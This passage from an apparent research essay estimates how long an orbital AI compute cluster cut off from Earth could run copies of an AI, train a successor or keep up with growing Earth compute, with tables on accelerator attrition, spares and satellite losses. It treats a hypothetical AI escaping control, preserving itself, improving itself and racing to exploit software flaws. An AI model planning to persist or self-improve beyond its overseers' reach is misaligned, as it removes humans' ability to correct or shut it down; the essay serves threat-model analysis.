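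| Level | Accelerators, middle estimate | Range | Power, middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running model | 8 | 2–75 | 8 kilowatts |
| 1,000 copies | 50 | 10–400 | 50 kilowatts |
| 10,000 copies | 500 | 100–4,000 | 500 kilowatts |
| A successor in six months | 19,000 | 1,900–190,000 | 19 megawatts |

The figure for 10,000 copies covers only the computing needed to run them. If they do AI research, they also need accelerators for experiments, which could easily double the total. Without laboratories or factories, they could do little research outside mathematics, software and the analysis of existing data.

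The reference cluster, with 1,000 accelerators, can support every level except training a successor within six months. An AI with no deadline could train for longer, but accelerator failures limit how much it gains. If 9 percent of the working accelerators failed each year and the rest ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations before its last accelerator failed, barely more than it took to train Grok 4. A training run of Grok 4's size would take 23 years at that speed, or about seven and a half years at 70 percent of peak. Either run would occupy every working accelerator, and the AI would also have to catch the silent errors that radiation causes during training.

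### How long the reference cluster stays capable

At the 9 percent attrition based on Meta's Llama 3 log, about 390 of the cluster's accelerators still work after ten years. The time until it drops below a threshold of *N* accelerators is

t = ln(1,000/N) / −ln(1 − a)

The table gives this time in years for the middle estimates. The 500 spares in it replace failed accelerators immediately and don't age in storage. The satellite loss rate of 5 percent a year is an assumption, because too few AI satellites have flown to measure one. Each lost satellite takes its accelerators and spares with it.

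| Conditions | Below 500 (10,000 copies) | Below 50 (1,000 copies) | Below 8 (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator failures only | 7 | 32 | 51 |
| With 500 spares | 13 | 37 | 56 |
| With satellite losses | 5 | 21 | 33 |
| With satellite losses and 500 spares | 8 | 24 | 37 |
| Attrition rises to 20% after six years, no spares or satellite losses | 7 | 17 | 25 |

Spares add five years at every level, but only three or four when satellites fail too. They are most valuable to the research workforce, which the AI would otherwise lose first.

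The model's size makes a bigger difference. Under the favorable assumptions, counting only accelerator failures, the cluster could support 10,000 copies for 24 years, 1,000 copies for 49 years and one copy for 66 years. Under the unfavorable assumptions, it could never run 10,000 copies, would fall below 1,000 after 10 years and could no longer hold even one after 27 years.

These are averages, and a small number of satellites can do much better or worse. If the cluster flew on eight satellites, each with a 5 percent yearly chance of loss, there would be a 20 percent chance that none was left after 33 years. The last eight accelerators would also probably be on different satellites, and the slow laser links between them would be a poor substitute for the connections inside a rack. Even if no satellite failed, the average one would have fewer than eight working accelerators after 29 years.

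The longer times in the table are also the least reliable. No accelerator has been running for 30 years, and a weakness shared by all the satellites could end every level of computing at once. If the satellites ran out of propellant after 12 years, for example, the AI would lose the capacity to run a single copy at the same time as the capacity to run a thousand.

An AI that needed only a few accelerators could switch the others off to make them last longer. If it ran 50 and kept 950 in reserve, and the idle ones failed at 3 percent a year, it could run 1,000 copies for about 65 years instead of 32. If 5 percent of the satellites were also lost each year, the time would increase only from 21 years to 30, because switching off a chip doesn't make the satellite carrying it last longer.

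### Larger fleets

In Forethought's slow scenario for Starship, about 4 gigawatts of computing go up during 2031. That is as much as 4,000 reference clusters.

If a fleet loses 9 percent of its accelerators a year, doubling its starting size adds 7.3 years before it shrinks below any given threshold. A larger fleet can also start above thresholds that a smaller one never reaches. A one-gigawatt fleet of a million accelerators would stay above the 19,000 needed for a Grok 4-sized training run for 42 years, or for 27 years if 5 percent of the satellites also failed each year. If the satellites stopped working at five years old, as their builders plan, the whole fleet would stop working within five years.

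The links between satellites could still prevent such training. According to van Berkel's formulas, a network of 8,000 racks on the ground can carry at least 45 times as much data between its two halves as a flat grid of 8,000 satellites with equally fast links, and at least ten times as much as a cube-shaped formation. But van Berkel and Forethought doubt training in orbit because of its cost and speed, and an AI with no other hardware might accept a run that took several times as long. Leicht expects training in space to be "fringe but doable" in the 2030s.

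The amount of computing in orbit when supplies stop matters more than small reductions in the hardware failure rate. A one-megawatt cluster could preserve an AI and let it do some work. A fleet of several gigawatts with fast links might also let it improve itself, at least for the first few years.

### A shrinking share of the world's computing

An AI in orbit might also have to compete with AIs on Earth, for example to find software flaws before someone else fixes them. Its share of the world's computing would then matter as well as the absolute amount it had.

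Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the combined computing speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that 12 to 16 million H100s' worth were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100s' worth. A reference accelerator is about as fast as two H100s, so OpenAI had roughly 800 times the computing speed of the reference cluster.

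Total computing capacity tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year while 9 percent of the cluster's accelerators failed, the cluster's share would shrink by a factor of 3/0.91, or 3.3, annually. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a lower growth rate in the latest measurement, from November 2026, when capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. It also found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales continue to grow at that rate, total capacity will too. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant.

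If the running total also grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the reference cluster would now have between 1/20,000 and 1/15,000 of it. Comparing how fast the chips can read their memory, which usually limits inference, gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the world total at 70 million terabytes per second in March 2026, about 15,000 times what a megawatt of current Nvidia hardware provides.

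The table shows how many times smaller the cluster's share becomes at different rates of growth on Earth.

| Yearly growth on Earth | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 | 390 | 150,000 |
| 2.6-fold | 2.9 | 190 | 36,000 |
| 1.3-fold | 1.4 | 6 | 35 |
| None | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Computing is unlikely to keep growing at the latest rate for another ten years. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and can't keep growing this fast unless AI transforms the economy. The 1.3-fold row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped rising, because chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Even then, the cluster's share would fall by a factor of 35 over a decade.

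Better spares and tougher chips can't prevent this decline, because nearly all of it comes from growth on Earth. At the 2.6-fold rate, a cluster's share would fall by a factor of 14,000 in ten years even if it never lost an accelerator. The decline would largely stop, however, if whatever cut the cluster off also halted chip production on Earth.

### Better software on old chips

Software improvements let the same chips do more, so the AI could offset 9 percent annual attrition by becoming 10 percent more efficient each year. Recent progress has been much faster. Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

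Old hardware could not benefit from all of that fall in cost, because part of it comes from newer chips and lower prices. Much of the rest comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones. A cut-off AI would have to train such a model itself, using accelerators that could otherwise run copies of the AI. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures suggest a slower rate of improvement. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much agent work. Newer chips with faster memory probably account for some of that gain too.

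Even a brief period of progress would extend the cluster's useful life. If efficiency doubled three times and then stopped improving, 63 accelerators could do the work that takes 500 today, and the cluster could support 10,000 copies for about 29 years instead of seven. After ten years, its 390 remaining accelerators would do about three times as much work as all 1,000 did at the start.

Cotra expects AIs to eventually run out of such software improvements, after which they can grow only by adding hardware. A cut-off cluster can't do that. Better software might let an old cluster do more each year than it did when it was new, but the cluster would still fall further behind AIs on Earth, which could use the same kinds of improvement on a growing number of newer chips.
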